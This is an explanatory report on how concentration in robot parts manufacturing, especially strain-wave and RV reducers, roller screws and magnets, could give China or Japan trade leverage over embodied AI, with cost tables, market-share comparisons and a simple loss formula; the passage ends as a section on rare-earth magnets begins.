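# Robot manufacturing concentration as a source of leverage over physically deployed AI

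## What a robot is made of, and when a supplier has leverage

Physically deployed AI, or embodied AI, acts through a machine such as a factory arm, a humanoid, a robot dog or a drone. These machines need motors, gearboxes, magnets, sensors and batteries, and a few countries, especially China and Japan, make a large part of the world's supply. If one of them stopped selling, its customers might have capable AI models but too few machines to run them in. Leverage is the ability to change another country's behaviour or capacity by withholding supply or threatening to. Whether a supplier has it depends a good deal on which part it can withhold.

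An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine, usually fixed in place, that welds, paints or moves goods in a factory. A humanoid has a human-like upper body and moves on two legs or on wheels. Robot dogs walk on four legs. Small drones need magnets and batteries, but they usually don't need the precision gearboxes used in robot arms and legs, because their motors turn the propellers directly.

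For decades, engineers programmed an industrial robot arm to repeat a fixed path, which works as long as every workpiece arrives in the same place at the same angle. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025), a primer based on the bank's equity research, contrasts that orderly setting with the warehouses, hospitals and homes for which companies are designing humanoids. There, the software has to choose movements based on what the cameras show. Developers now use vision-language-action models for this, which they make by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output movements. The resulting model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of positions for the arms and hands.

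General-purpose models have started to do some of the work of specialised robot models. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) trained a single vision-language-action model for 100 simulated chores, then routed 14 of them to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some that the specialised model could not. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) cites several evaluations in which general-purpose models issued robot actions directly, though their reliability varied by task.

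A robot that can switch tasks on instruction is worth more than one that repeats a weld, so a country that cannot get robots has more to lose than it used to. It may also lose training data, since fleets of working robots are one way to collect it. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) notes that vision-language-action models still need a lot of training data, and Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) describes real-world recordings of sensors and motors as scarce and costly. If general-purpose models come to control robots well without such recordings, losing that data would matter less, but the country would still need the robots.

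### From command to movement

Take a humanoid lifting a box from a table, and follow only the elbow.

The AI model outputs a target position for the arm. In Helix, a system from the American company Figure AI, a slow vision-language model feeds a faster model that issues movements 200 times a second, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. A motion controller then works out how each joint must move to reach the target without toppling the robot. It uses an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures rotation and acceleration, to keep the robot balanced. These parts can be ordinary. The open-source robot in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025), which is 0.8 metres tall and weighs 16 kilograms, uses a small Intel PC in its torso, a phone-grade motion sensor, and a battery that lasts about half an hour.

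At the elbow, a circuit board called the servo drive receives the target angle and feeds current from the battery into the motor's copper windings. The current turns the windings into electromagnets, which push and pull on permanent magnets attached to the rotor and make it spin. The permanent magnets are usually rare-earth magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Stronger magnets let a motor of a given size produce more twisting force (torque), which matters in a limb that has to carry its own motors.

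The motor alone spins too fast, and with too little torque, to lift much. It might turn at 3,000 revolutions a minute with a torque of 0.5 newton-metres. A precision gearbox called a reducer, with a ratio of 100 to 1, lowers the speed to 30 revolutions a minute and raises the torque to 50 newton-metres, ignoring friction. The elbow can then bend through a right angle in half a second and hold about 14 kilograms at the end of a 35-centimetre forearm, ignoring the forearm's own weight.

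A position sensor, or encoder, measures the joint's angle, and in many designs a torque sensor measures the load. The servo drive compares the measured angle with the target and adjusts the current, often a thousand or more times a second.

A motor, reducer, position sensor and drive together make up an actuator. Some joints need a straight push instead of a rotation, so they use a planetary roller screw in place of the reducer. Threaded rollers between a nut and a shaft convert the motor's rotation into strong linear movement. A typical factory arm has six joints and a robot dog has twelve. A humanoid has 20 to 40 main actuators, not counting those in the fingers.

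These parts are useless without each other. An assembler with 29 of the 30 reducers that a robot needs has no robot to sell.

### What the parts cost

A bill of materials lists a robot's parts and their costs. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026) puts actuators at 40 to 60 percent of the total, with sensing a distant second. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) projects the shares for 2030 and defines the categories slightly differently.

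| Part of the humanoid | McKinsey, 2026 | Bank of America Institute, projected for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | 51% (linear 27%, rotary 24%) |
| Hands | mostly within actuators and sensing | 19% |
| Sensing | 10–20% | 4% |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | 10% |
| Battery and energy system | 5–10% | 4% |
| Structure | 5–10% | no separate figure |
| Other | 10–15% | 12% |

Much of the disagreement over sensing comes from the hands, which contain both small actuators and touch sensors. The joint actuators' share of cost also depends on the robot's design. The robot maker Humanoid's *BOM Costs* page, citing the research firm Interact Analysis, puts that share at just over 30 percent in elaborate humanoids and more than 50 percent in simple ones, because simple ones leave out the dexterous hands and expensive sensors.

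Analysts produce these figures by picking a reference robot, counting its parts and pricing them, because the industry is still developing and can't yet be audited as a whole. Bank of America's analysts state their assumptions. Their 2025 estimate of $35,000 in parts assumes 16 rotary and 14 linear actuators, a particular type of reducer, planetary roller screws, fairly simple hands, one depth camera, one laser scanner, and Chinese-made components wherever possible. Different hands or a different country of origin would change the total. Roland Berger combined a market model with interviews and desk research, and expects actuators to make up $4,000 of the $11,000 in parts of an advanced humanoid in 2035, or 36 percent. McKinsey gives no method for its shares.

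Estimates of the total vary even more. McKinsey estimates that parts cost $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, while Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) puts the 2024 cost of one humanoid in high-income countries at around $200,000, which may include more than parts. In all of these breakdowns, though, the parts that move the joints account for the largest share of the cost.

But a part's share of the cost is a poor guide to the leverage it gives. In the 2030 projection, the energy system accounts for only 4 percent of the cost, yet a robot can't run without a battery. A government deciding which part to withhold would care more about how long its customer would have to go without the part than about its price.

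### How dependence becomes power

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert O. Hirschman, sets out the basic argument. Any government can close its borders to trade, so every trading relationship contains a possible threat. The threat is strong when the partner would suffer from the interruption and could not easily switch to someone else. Hirschman called this the influence effect. A state could increase it by choosing partners for whom an interruption would be long and painful, while keeping its own alternatives open. According to an article on interest.co.nz, other economists rarely cited the book at first, though its ideas have since attracted much more attention.

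David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton have since tested Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less influence than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their result concerns trade as a whole, so a country can have strong influence by that measure and still have no leverage over the supply of a specific part, such as ball bearings.

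Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks. Their main case is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks and connected some 11,000 institutions by 2016. Banks joined because other banks had joined, and this created a hub that a government could use. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the phenomenon by the bargaining advantage it yields, which a state may gain without ever cutting anyone off.

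A state with a hub on its territory also needs the legal and institutional means to control it. The European Union had SWIFT within its borders but fragmented financial regulation, and Farrell and Newman found that it could exercise control only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions. The United States had the legal tools to collect data from internet companies but not to make them cut other countries off. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because there are too many sellers for any single point to control supply.

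Robot parts are harder to replace than oil but easier to replace than SWIFT. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with everyone still in it, whereas a robot maker can switch to another supplier of reducers without waiting for its competitors to do the same. The only obstacle is that good reducers are hard to make. A parts supplier's leverage therefore depends mainly on how easily its customers can switch, as Hirschman's work suggests, though Farrell and Newman add that a government needs both a point of control and the institutions to use it.

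### Four conditions for leverage

From these accounts one can derive four conditions that a part has to meet before its supplier has much leverage.

A supplier has leverage only if a few producers dominate the supply and are located in one country or in countries willing to act together. Their dominance should be measured by their share of the exact part, at the grade the buyer needs. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of world capacity for the components of a shoulder actuator between 30 percent (driver boards) and 90 percent (permanent magnets), so a single percentage for "actuators" would hide how much the share varies by part.

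For a supplier to have leverage, the replacement time must be long. This is the time from the day supply stops until the buyer has enough of an adequate substitute, including the months of testing after it finds a willing seller. According to McKinsey, the compact reducers in humanoid joints require dedicated tooling, measuring equipment and lengthy qualification. An adequate substitute does not have to be identical, though. Bank of America Institute expects some makers to replace planetary roller screws with ball screws, or one type of reducer with another in the legs, to save money. A buyer under embargo would have a stronger reason to try such swaps.

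The supplier's government must know which shipments contain the part and who will end up with them, and it must have the legal power to stop them. Parts can be hard to trace because they travel through third countries and inside finished motors. A licence requirement helps the government both trace and stop exports, because exporters have to name the final user and the government can refuse the licence.

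Stopping the trade must also hurt the supplying country less than the target. The supplying country loses sales at once and may lose the customer for good. Farrell and Newman recount that the American decision to bar the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its supply chains appears to have pushed Beijing to seriously rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. The target could also retaliate. China is exposed to this because its humanoid makers depend on processors from mostly American firms and on European and Japanese grinding machines.

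### Estimating the loss

A simple formula turns the middle of this argument into a number:

lost output = monthly output affected × (replacement time in months − months of stock), never below zero

"Output affected" means the robots that cannot be shipped without the withheld part. If exports resume before the buyer finds a substitute, the relevant period is the length of the interruption rather than the replacement time.

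Suppose a country assembles 1,000 humanoids a month and buys 90 percent of its bearings from one foreign supplier, which then stops selling. Bearing makers elsewhere that serve the car industry have spare capacity and can deliver a suitable model in three months. The assemblers hold four months of stock. The loss is 900 robots a month × (3 − 4) months, which is negative and so counts as zero. The supplier has given up its 90 percent share of the market without interrupting assembly.

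The same country buys only 40 percent of its roller screws from that supplier. The other screw makers are already running at full capacity, a new production line takes 18 months to build and qualify, and the assemblers hold two months of stock. Now the loss is 400 robots a month × (18 − 2) months, or 6,400 robots, which is more than six months of national production.

The loss could be larger, because the calculation assumes that 40 percent of the robots use the supplier's screws and the rest use someone else's. If every robot instead took its knee screws from this supplier and its arm screws from elsewhere, the supplier's share of purchases would still be 40 percent, but all 1,000 robots a month would wait for knees and the loss would rise to 16,000. An assembler's parts list can show which case applies, whereas the market share is the same in both.

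The fourth condition depends on prices. In the milder case, if a robot sells for $50,000 and contains 14 of the screws at $200 each, the target loses $320 million in robot sales. The supplier loses about $1.1 million a month, or $20 million over the 18 months, which is a sixteenth of the target's loss. If the customer never returns, the supplier goes on losing that monthly sum. Such lopsided losses are typical when a cheap part goes into an expensive machine. Profits would be a better measure than sales for both sides, but they are harder to find.

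It also makes the threat cheap to guard against. An extra sixteen months' supply of screws would cost the target about $18 million and reduce the loss to zero, provided the target buys them before the dispute begins, the supplier is willing to sell that many, and nobody redesigns the knee in the meantime. A redesign is a serious risk because the industry is young.

The formula is crude in other ways. Substitutes tend to arrive gradually, so some output returns before the replacement time is up. Losses from several missing parts also can't simply be added together, because a robot that lacks both a screw and a reducer should be counted only once. If both shortages hit the same production, the longer one determines the loss.

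It also counts only new robots. Under an embargo on parts, robots already in use keep working until something breaks. A sturdy factory arm may last years before then. Roland Berger estimates that advanced robotic hands last less than one year in heavy use, so a country that relied on humanoids for fine work would need a steady supply of spares just to keep its existing robots working.

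## Actuators, reducers and screws

The elbow described earlier needed a reducer that turns 3,000 revolutions a minute into 30. Ordinary gears usually need several stages to do this, which add weight and leave small gaps between the teeth. Engineers therefore tend to put strain-wave reducers in a robot's lighter joints and cycloidal reducers in the heavy joints of factory arms. Humanoids may also have planetary gears in their legs, and roller screws where a limb needs a straight push. Japanese companies have long led in most of these parts. Chinese companies have caught up in some of them, but estimates of their progress vary widely.

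### How a strain-wave reducer works

A strain-wave reducer, also known as a harmonic reducer, has three main parts. The outer part is a rigid steel ring with teeth on its inner surface. A steel cup fits inside the ring and has teeth around the outside of its rim and a wall thin enough to bend. The wave generator, an oval plug with a ball bearing around its edge, fits inside the cup. The motor turns this plug.

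The plug stretches the round rim of the cup into an oval. The cup's teeth press into the ring's teeth at the two ends of the oval and don't touch them at the sides. As the motor turns the plug, the oval turns with it, so the two places where the teeth meet travel around the ring. The bearing lets the plug turn inside the cup, so the cup doesn't spin with it.

If the ring has 202 teeth and the cup has 200, each meeting place passes all 202 ring teeth in one full turn of the plug. Each of those teeth must mesh with a tooth on the cup. Because the cup has two fewer teeth, it has to turn backwards by two of its 200 teeth, or one hundredth of a revolution.

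ratio = flexible teeth ÷ (rigid teeth − flexible teeth) = 200 ÷ (202 − 200) = 100

If engineers bolt the ring to the upper arm and the cup to the forearm, the motor turns 100 times for each full turn of the joint. A cup with 160 teeth in a ring of 162 would give a ratio of 80 to 1. The ring normally has two more teeth than the cup because the teeth mesh at two opposite places.

Many teeth mesh at once in a strain-wave reducer, so the joint has very little backlash, the free play when its motor changes direction. HKEXnews' *行業概覽*, the industry chapter of a 2026 draft prospectus from a Chinese reducer maker, puts backlash below half an arcminute for strain-wave reducers and at 5 to 10 arcminutes for planetary gearboxes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree. At the end of a 35-centimetre forearm, half an arcminute of play in the elbow lets the hand move 0.05 millimetres, while 10 arcminutes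 lets it move 1 millimetre. Play in the shoulder and wrist adds to that, so the hand may miss a small hole.

The drawback is that the cup bends constantly. Each turn of the plug pushes every part of the rim outwards twice, so at 3,000 revolutions a minute the steel flexes 6,000 times a minute, or 360 million times in 1,000 hours. A tiny flaw in the steel, or a scratch from machining, can grow into a crack long before then.

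### Cycloidal reducers, planetary gears and roller screws

A cycloidal reducer also relies on a small difference between two counts, here of lobes and pins, but none of its parts has to bend. A disc with rounded lobes sits inside a ring of steel pins, which has one more pin than the disc has lobes. An off-centre crank pushes the disc around the inside of the ring, and each turn of the crank turns the disc back by one lobe. A disc with 39 lobes in a ring of 40 pins therefore gives a reduction of 39 to 1. The version common in factory robots, the RV (rotary vector) reducer, adds ordinary gears before the crank. If those gears give 3 to 1, the total is about 120 to 1. Many pins share the load at once, so the reducer is stiff and can withstand heavy loads and shocks.

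A planetary gearbox is simpler. A central gear drives several gears around it, which roll inside a toothed ring. It's usually cheaper and copes well with impacts, but it has more play. The prospectus on HKEXnews compares the three:

| | Strain-wave | Cycloidal (RV) | Planetary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash (arcminutes) | under 0.5 | under 1 | 5–10 |
| Torque (newton-metres) | 0.5–1,000 | 100–28,000 | 10–10,000 |
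| Ratio | 30–160 | 30–250 | 3–512 |
| Typical place | arms, wrists, small joints | base and shoulder of heavy factory arms | light arms, conveyors, machines where cost matters most |

In a planetary roller screw, the motor turns the nut and the rollers drive the shaft forwards. If each turn moves the shaft 5 millimetres, the elbow motor, with its 0.5 newton-metres of torque, would push at 25 centimetres a second with a force of about 630 newtons, ignoring friction, which is enough to lift 64 kilograms. The force is 2π times the torque, divided by the travel per turn. A ball screw works similarly but uses steel balls instead of rollers. Rollers touch the thread in many more places than balls, which touch it only at small points, so a roller screw of the same size can carry more and last longer, but it has many more threads to cut accurately.

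Sources disagree about which joints of a humanoid use which reducer. According to the prospectus, a humanoid uses about 20 strain-wave reducers, in the wrists, elbows, hips and shoulders, while a six-axis factory arm uses an average of three. *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, puts RV reducers in the hips, legs and shoulders. Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese company that leads in strain-wave reducers, also offers planetary gears for legs. KIJIKUL's *ハーモニック株はなぜ下がる？* (2026), a Japanese analysis of the company's shares, explains that arms need precision while legs have to withstand impacts.

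Each of these counts can be true of some robot, because designers haven't settled on one layout. But the count of 20 looks high for the robots on sale now, and a company that sells strain-wave reducers has a reason to prefer the larger number. By the prospectus's own figures, humanoids took about 11 percent of the 1.4 million strain-wave reducers shipped for robots in China in 2025. That is roughly 150,000 reducers for some 15,200 humanoids, or about ten each.

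### What makes them hard to copy

Making thousands of reducers or screws that behave the same way is harder than learning how they work, since the principles are old and anyone can take a reducer apart and measure it. In a roller screw, the rollers share the load only if their threads match. If one roller is a few thousandths of a millimetre too thick, it carries more than its share and wears out early. In a strain-wave reducer, the steel, heat treatment and tooth shape together determine how long its flexible cup lasts.

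Small failure rates also add up across a robot. If 1 percent of joints fail in their first year, a robot with 30 joints has about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰). *人形机器人商业化提速 国产精密减速器需跨过一致性门槛*, a June 2026 article in China's *Securities Times* (证券时报), reports that the leading Chinese reducers meet humanoids' basic requirements for torque and for maintaining accuracy. Shi Zhaoyao, a member of China's national committee on reducer standards, told the newspaper that consistency in large batches remains a major challenge. The joint maker Quanzhibo reports that its automated line in Wuxi finishes a joint every 90 seconds and that more than 96 percent pass inspection the first time. Its founder, Chen Wankai, complains that the industry has no common tests for accuracy, joint life, heat or noise, so each company repeats the work.

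China's new national standards for strain-wave reducers take effect in April 2027, according to *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The standards, the first major revision in more than 30 years, cover quality requirements and test procedures. A shared test would help buyers compare an unfamiliar supplier with a familiar one, so they could replace a supplier faster after a cut-off. It wouldn't eliminate the delay, because a buyer that wants to see a reducer survive 7,000 hours of continuous running has to wait almost ten months, unless it speeds up the test with heavier loads.

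### Who makes the parts

Harmonic Drive Systems makes strain-wave reducers in Japan, the United States and Germany. Its sales from April to September 2026 rose 30 percent to ¥36.1 billion, and KIJIKUL attributes the growth mainly to factory robots and chip-making equipment. AI robots and humanoids brought in ¥1.2 billion, about 3 percent of sales. The company expects full mass production for its large humanoid projects between 2028 and 2030.

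Nabtesco, another Japanese company, leads in RV reducers and says it supplies around 60 percent of the world's reducers for medium and large robot joints. Its orders rose by a third in the first half of 2026, according to Quartr's *Nabtesco (6268) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, though the group also sells many other products. TrendForce's *Promising Future for Humanoid Robots Spurs Growth in Reducer Industry* also lists Sumitomo of Japan among the main suppliers, and describes the market for planetary reducers as fragmented. Buyers of planetary gears have options outside Japan and China, including Apex Dynamics of Taiwan. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that Apex's reducer business was growing because of demand from humanoid makers.

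Leaderdrive (绿的谐波) of Suzhou, also called Green Harmonic, is China's largest maker of strain-wave reducers. According to its reply to a regulatory inquiry (绿的谐波, 2026), it made 433,700 of them in 2025, up from 206,400 in 2023. Its factories could have made 640,000 that year. Its smaller Chinese competitors include Laifual and Han's. Shuanghuan and Chietom are the main Chinese challengers in RV reducers, and Cheung reports that Shuanghuan supplies Tesla's Optimus humanoid and the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree.

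European companies matter most in screws. According to Cheung, Schaeffler of Germany and the Japanese firms THK and NSK together hold 90 percent of China's market for high-end ball screws. In 2023, four out of five planetary roller screws sold in China came from abroad, although several Chinese firms have entered the market.

Schaeffler and NSK are also large bearing makers. Most bearings are easy to replace, and China exported them at an average of about $6,300 a tonne in 2024, according to the prospectus. But that average doesn't show who can make the special bearing a strain-wave reducer needs, which fits around the wave generator and has to flex with its oval shape.

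Position sensors are another weak point for China. Foreign makers, led by Tamagawa Seiki of Japan and Heidenhain of Germany, still have nearly half of the Chinese market, while the largest domestic maker, Yuheng Optics, has about 9 percent.

Some companies buy these parts and sell the finished actuator. Two of them, Sanhua and Tuopu, are Chinese car-parts suppliers known for their reported work on Optimus. According to reports collected in The Body Problem's *Sinew*, an essay that compares trade data with company filings, Sanhua appears to supply linear actuators, Tuopu rotary joints, Leaderdrive strain-wave reducers and Xinjian roller screws. A widely repeated report of a $685 million order for Sanhua comes from the Chinese outlet 36kr, and Tesla hasn't confirmed the order. There is firmer evidence that suppliers are preparing, since Thailand's Board of Investment approved plans in February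 2026 by Sanhua, Tuopu, Xinjian and two other Chinese companies to build factories for Tesla robot parts.

Elon Musk told investors in 2025 that the supply chain for humanoids was "non-existent" and that Tesla would have to make many of the parts itself. Both accounts could be partly right if Tesla buys modules now and plans to replace them later. Sanhua and Tuopu still buy many precision parts from Japan and Europe. One actuator might contain a Japanese bearing, be assembled in a Chinese-owned factory in Thailand, and be installed in an American robot.

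Figure AI, another American company, designs its own actuators and assembles its core technology in California. Boston Dynamics is developing actuators with Hyundai Mobis, the South Korean car-parts maker. Both approaches make it harder for a single module supplier to stop production, though either may still depend on imported bearings or magnets.

### Why the market shares disagree

MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from a German institute that studies China, describes the country as heavily dependent on Japan and Europe for high-end robot parts. According to Humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*, J.P. Morgan estimates that Leaderdrive has 30 to 40 percent of China's strain-wave market. According to The Body Problem, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, put domestic companies' share of China's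 robot component supply at roughly 30 percent in November 2025.

| Estimate | Market | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Drive group: about 85% | Strain-wave reducers, world | 2023 | HDIN Research, cited by Cheung and The Body Problem |
| Leaderdrive: 15% | Strain-wave reducers, world | 2023 | Cheung |
| Harmonic Drive Systems: 38% | Strain-wave reducers, China | 2022 | Cheung |
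| Harmonic Drive Systems: 4.4% of units, 8.8% of revenue | Strain-wave reducers for robots, China | 2025 | HKEXnews |
| Leaderdrive: 27.5% of units, 27.6% of revenue | Strain-wave reducers for robots, China | 2025 | HKEXnews |
| Domestic suppliers: about 30% | All robot components, China | published 2025 | US commission, cited by The Body Problem |
| Imports: about 70% | Precision actuators, China | published 2025 | US commission, cited by The Body Problem |
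| Imports: about 90% | Ball screws, China | published 2025 | US commission, cited by The Body Problem |
| Imports: about 80% | Planetary roller screws, China | 2023 | Cheung |

The 85 percent figure is a single estimate that other writers have repeated. It and the other reported shares can't all measure the same thing, because 85 percent plus Leaderdrive's 15 percent for the same year leaves nothing for the smaller makers, which Cheung puts at 1 to 5 percent each.

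The 85 percent figure also cannot be Harmonic Drive Systems' share of the number of reducers sold in 2025. The prospectus does not name competitors, but its descriptions of two of them match Leaderdrive and Harmonic Drive Systems. By its figures, robot makers in China bought about 1.36 million strain-wave reducers that year, of which Harmonic Drive Systems sold 60,000. To reach 85 percent of units worldwide, the company would have had to sell more than seven million to other buyers, even if no competitor sold them any. Its capacity for 2026 is 3.47 million, according to 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of brokers' research.

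The company's share is higher when measured by value. The prospectus puts world sales of strain-wave reducers for robots at 3.3 billion yuan in 2025, including 1.3 billion in China. If Harmonic Drive Systems had made every sale outside China, its share would have been 64 percent. The older figure may have been right for 2023, or for a wider market that includes chip-making machines, surgical robots and spacecraft.

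Unit sales and revenue give different pictures of the market because suppliers' prices differ. Dividing revenue by units sold to Chinese robot makers gives about 1,900 yuan ($290) per reducer for Harmonic Drive Systems, about 960 yuan for Leaderdrive, and about 570 yuan for the company behind the prospectus. Part of the gap may reflect larger or more accurate models. The world average in 2024 was around $234, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026(Status and Outlook)*.

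The prospectus deserves some suspicion because the applicant paid a consultancy for the data and comes second in the ranking. But the data are reasonably consistent with Leaderdrive's own report. The consultancy attributes 374,000 robot reducers to Leaderdrive, which reports making 433,700 reducers of all kinds.

How the market is defined can affect the figures as much as the year chosen. Global Times cites an estimate of 3.8 billion yuan for China's strain-wave reducer market in 2025, almost three times the prospectus's figure for robots alone. Some Japanese reducers also enter China inside finished robot arms, so a table of reducers sold to Chinese robot makers would omit them. Harmonic Drive Systems attributes a sharp rise in orders from Japanese robot makers partly to those makers' growing sales in China (*Financial Results for the 1st-Half of the Fiscal Year Ending March 31*, 2025).

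This also helps explain the localisation rate of 30 percent. Four of the top five suppliers of strain-wave reducers for robots in 2025 were Chinese, and together they had 71 percent of units and about 55 percent of revenue. A rate for all robot components combines these reducers with screws and sensors, where foreign companies are much stronger. Chinese factories also make a great many actuators, so an import share of 70 percent is plausible only if "precision" actuators means a narrow class of accurate ones.

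The figures for screws agree better, but readers can easily confuse a market in which three companies supply 90 percent of high-end ball screws with one in which 90 percent of all ball screws are imported. MERICS reports that China "controls 63 percent of the key companies" in the humanoid supply chain, but that is a share of firms, and it doesn't reflect how much each one makes.

The data suggest that China is strong in ordinary strain-wave reducers and joint assembly but depends on foreign suppliers for roller screws, high-end ball screws and, to a lesser degree, RV reducers.

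### The machines behind the parts

A country that makes its own reducers may still make them on imported machines. Zhang Yueming, chief scientist at Chietom, says that Chinese factories make over 80 percent of RV reducers, according to Cheung. But China imports about 90 percent of the equipment used to make them, mostly from Japan. The most demanding equipment includes grinding machines, which use an abrasive wheel to remove the last few thousandths of a millimetre from hardened steel. Companies that build gear and thread grinders include Mitsui Seiki in Japan, Reishauer in Switzerland, Klingelnberg in Germany and Drake in the United States.

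Trade statistics are a poor guide to the market for grinding machines. The Body Problem finds that American factories make about $1.1 billion worth a year, against imports of roughly $140 million, mostly from Germany, Taiwan and Japan. It concludes that the United States has a manufacturing base in these machines with no parallel in advanced chips. Yet about 99 percent of the imported machines are simple sharpeners without computer control, and the average import cost $608. The totals don't show how many of the domestic or imported machines could grind a roller screw.

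China also depends on foreign suppliers for the computer controls in machine tools. Fanuc and Mitsubishi of Japan and Siemens of Germany have 69 percent of the Chinese market, according to the US commission, although Beijing had aimed for 80 percent domestic supply.

Withholding machines takes effect slowly. A Chinese factory that already owns a Japanese grinder can keep making reducers with it for years if it can get spare parts and service. An embargo would mainly prevent the factory from expanding. It would have the most effect when demand was rising quickly, and little effect in the month after a crisis.

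Manufacturers can also avoid some grinding. Hard turning, which cuts hardened steel with a very hard tool, has replaced it in some uses. According to 中财网, Chinese makers of strain-wave reducers have lowered their costs by cutting teeth faster and have developed their own tooth shapes, which brokers believe will avoid foreign patents. Such methods may not be accurate enough for every screw, but they reduce the number of parts that depend on foreign grinders.

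### Japan's leverage and China's

If Japan stopped selling strain-wave reducers to Chinese robot makers, the main delay in replacing them would be testing. Chinese robot makers bought about 60,000 from Harmonic Drive Systems in 2025, or 5,000 a month, while Leaderdrive alone had unused capacity of about 17,000 a month. Leaderdrive's figure is theoretical and ignores time lost switching between models, but it leaves a wide margin.

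If testing took six months and buyers held two months of stock, they would lose four months of the affected output. At three reducers per factory arm, that comes to about 6,700 arms, less than 2 percent of the industrial robots shipped in China in 2025. The loss would be larger if some arms needed a grade that Leaderdrive can't make. Even so, Japan has little leverage over China through ordinary strain-wave reducers.

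Japan's position is stronger in RV reducers, high-end screws and the machines that make them. A few firms dominate these markets, and new production takes long enough to start that a cut-off would hurt. Japan would need Germany's cooperation to restrict screws, because Schaeffler, which also makes them, is German. Both countries already license exports of the most accurate machine tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some 40 countries. A large grinding machine is easier to trace than a small reducer, which can leave Japan inside a robot arm or a chip-making tool.

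Stopping sales to China might cost Japan's reducer makers little at first. Harmonic Drive Systems expected its Shanghai subsidiary to bring in ¥3.8 billion in 2025, compared with group sales of ¥57 billion. Japanese robot makers that sell to China would lose more, and Beijing could retaliate by withholding the magnets that Japanese motors need.

China could use its reducer and joint suppliers to make Tesla pay more and wait longer for parts, but Tesla would have alternatives. If Beijing stopped Leaderdrive, Sanhua and Tuopu from supplying it, Tesla could turn to suppliers in Japan, Europe, South Korea or Taiwan, or make more parts itself. The wait could be long, because Harmonic Drive Systems took ¥50.4 billion of orders between April and September 2026, about 40 percent more than it delivered, and many came from makers of chip equipment. The company doesn't plan to release its dedicated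 humanoid gearheads until March 2027, or the matching actuators until that December.

A stockpile would help, as with the screws in the earlier example, but parts can go out of date. By the end of 2025 Leaderdrive had written off about 22 percent of the value of its inventory, partly because newer versions had replaced some of its products. The planned factories in Thailand would also complicate a Chinese embargo. Beijing can stop parts at its border more easily than it can control what a Chinese-owned factory does abroad, though such a factory may still need components from China.

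Japan is losing its lead fastest in strain-wave reducers. Harmonic Drive Systems had an estimated 38 percent of the Chinese market in 2022 and under 10 percent of the Chinese robot market in 2025. Those estimates cover different markets, so the real fall may be smaller. But the company expected its Shanghai subsidiary's sales to drop by about a third in 2025, while Leaderdrive's output has more than doubled in two years. Humanoid Alpha's *Harmonic Drive Systems*, an investor's analysis, puts the Japanese company's operating profit at about 4 percent of sales in the year to March 2026, less than an unchallenged monopolist would usually earn. The margin then rose to nearly 12 percent over the next six months, as factories and chip-equipment makers started ordering again.

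Harmonic Drive Systems has responded by buying parts and assembling products in China with local partners, and by expanding production in North America. In September 2026 it agreed with NPR-Riken to develop a resin strain-wave reducer, according to Daiwa Investor Relations. Assembly in China may help it keep customers there, but it moves some of the work out of Tokyo's control.

The other leads may erode too, because high sales volumes help suppliers learn. Japanese suppliers developed by selling to one another and to a huge car industry, and China's robot makers now offer their suppliers a similar market at home. Volume may not be enough, though. The Body Problem cites South Korea, which uses more robots per worker than any other country but makes less than half of its robot materials and components at home. The essay gives no source for the latter figure.

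Cheung expects the foreign lead to disappear over the medium to long term unless governments restrict China's access to the technology. Restrictions could delay Chinese companies that need foreign machines. But they would also give Chinese buyers a reason to accept slightly worse domestic parts, which would give the makers of those parts the orders and experience they lack. The effect is likely to depend on the product. An embargo on strain-wave reducers would mostly help Leaderdrive, while one on thread grinders could slow the whole Chinese screw industry for years.

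For now, neither side is building as fast as forecasts of humanoid demand would suggest. Leaderdrive has postponed its new plant from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, after using only 43 percent of its capacity in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025. Much of the Japanese and Chinese reducer capacity meant for humanoids may therefore become available at about the same time. Until then, a sudden rise in orders could make good reducers scarce on both sides, even without an embargo.

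## Motors and rare-earth magnets

Every reducer and screw needs a motor, and almost every motor in a humanoid contains rare-earth magnets. China's position is much stronger in magnets than in gearboxes. China restricted magnet exports in April 2025, so the argument about leverage can draw on a real case.

### Why small motors need neodymium

A motor's torque depends on the magnetic field crossing its copper windings, the current in the windings, and the size of the rotor. A humanoid's forearm has little room for a bigger rotor, and more current soon overheats the motor because the heat in the copper grows with the square of the current. Designers therefore strengthen the field by using the strongest magnets they can buy.

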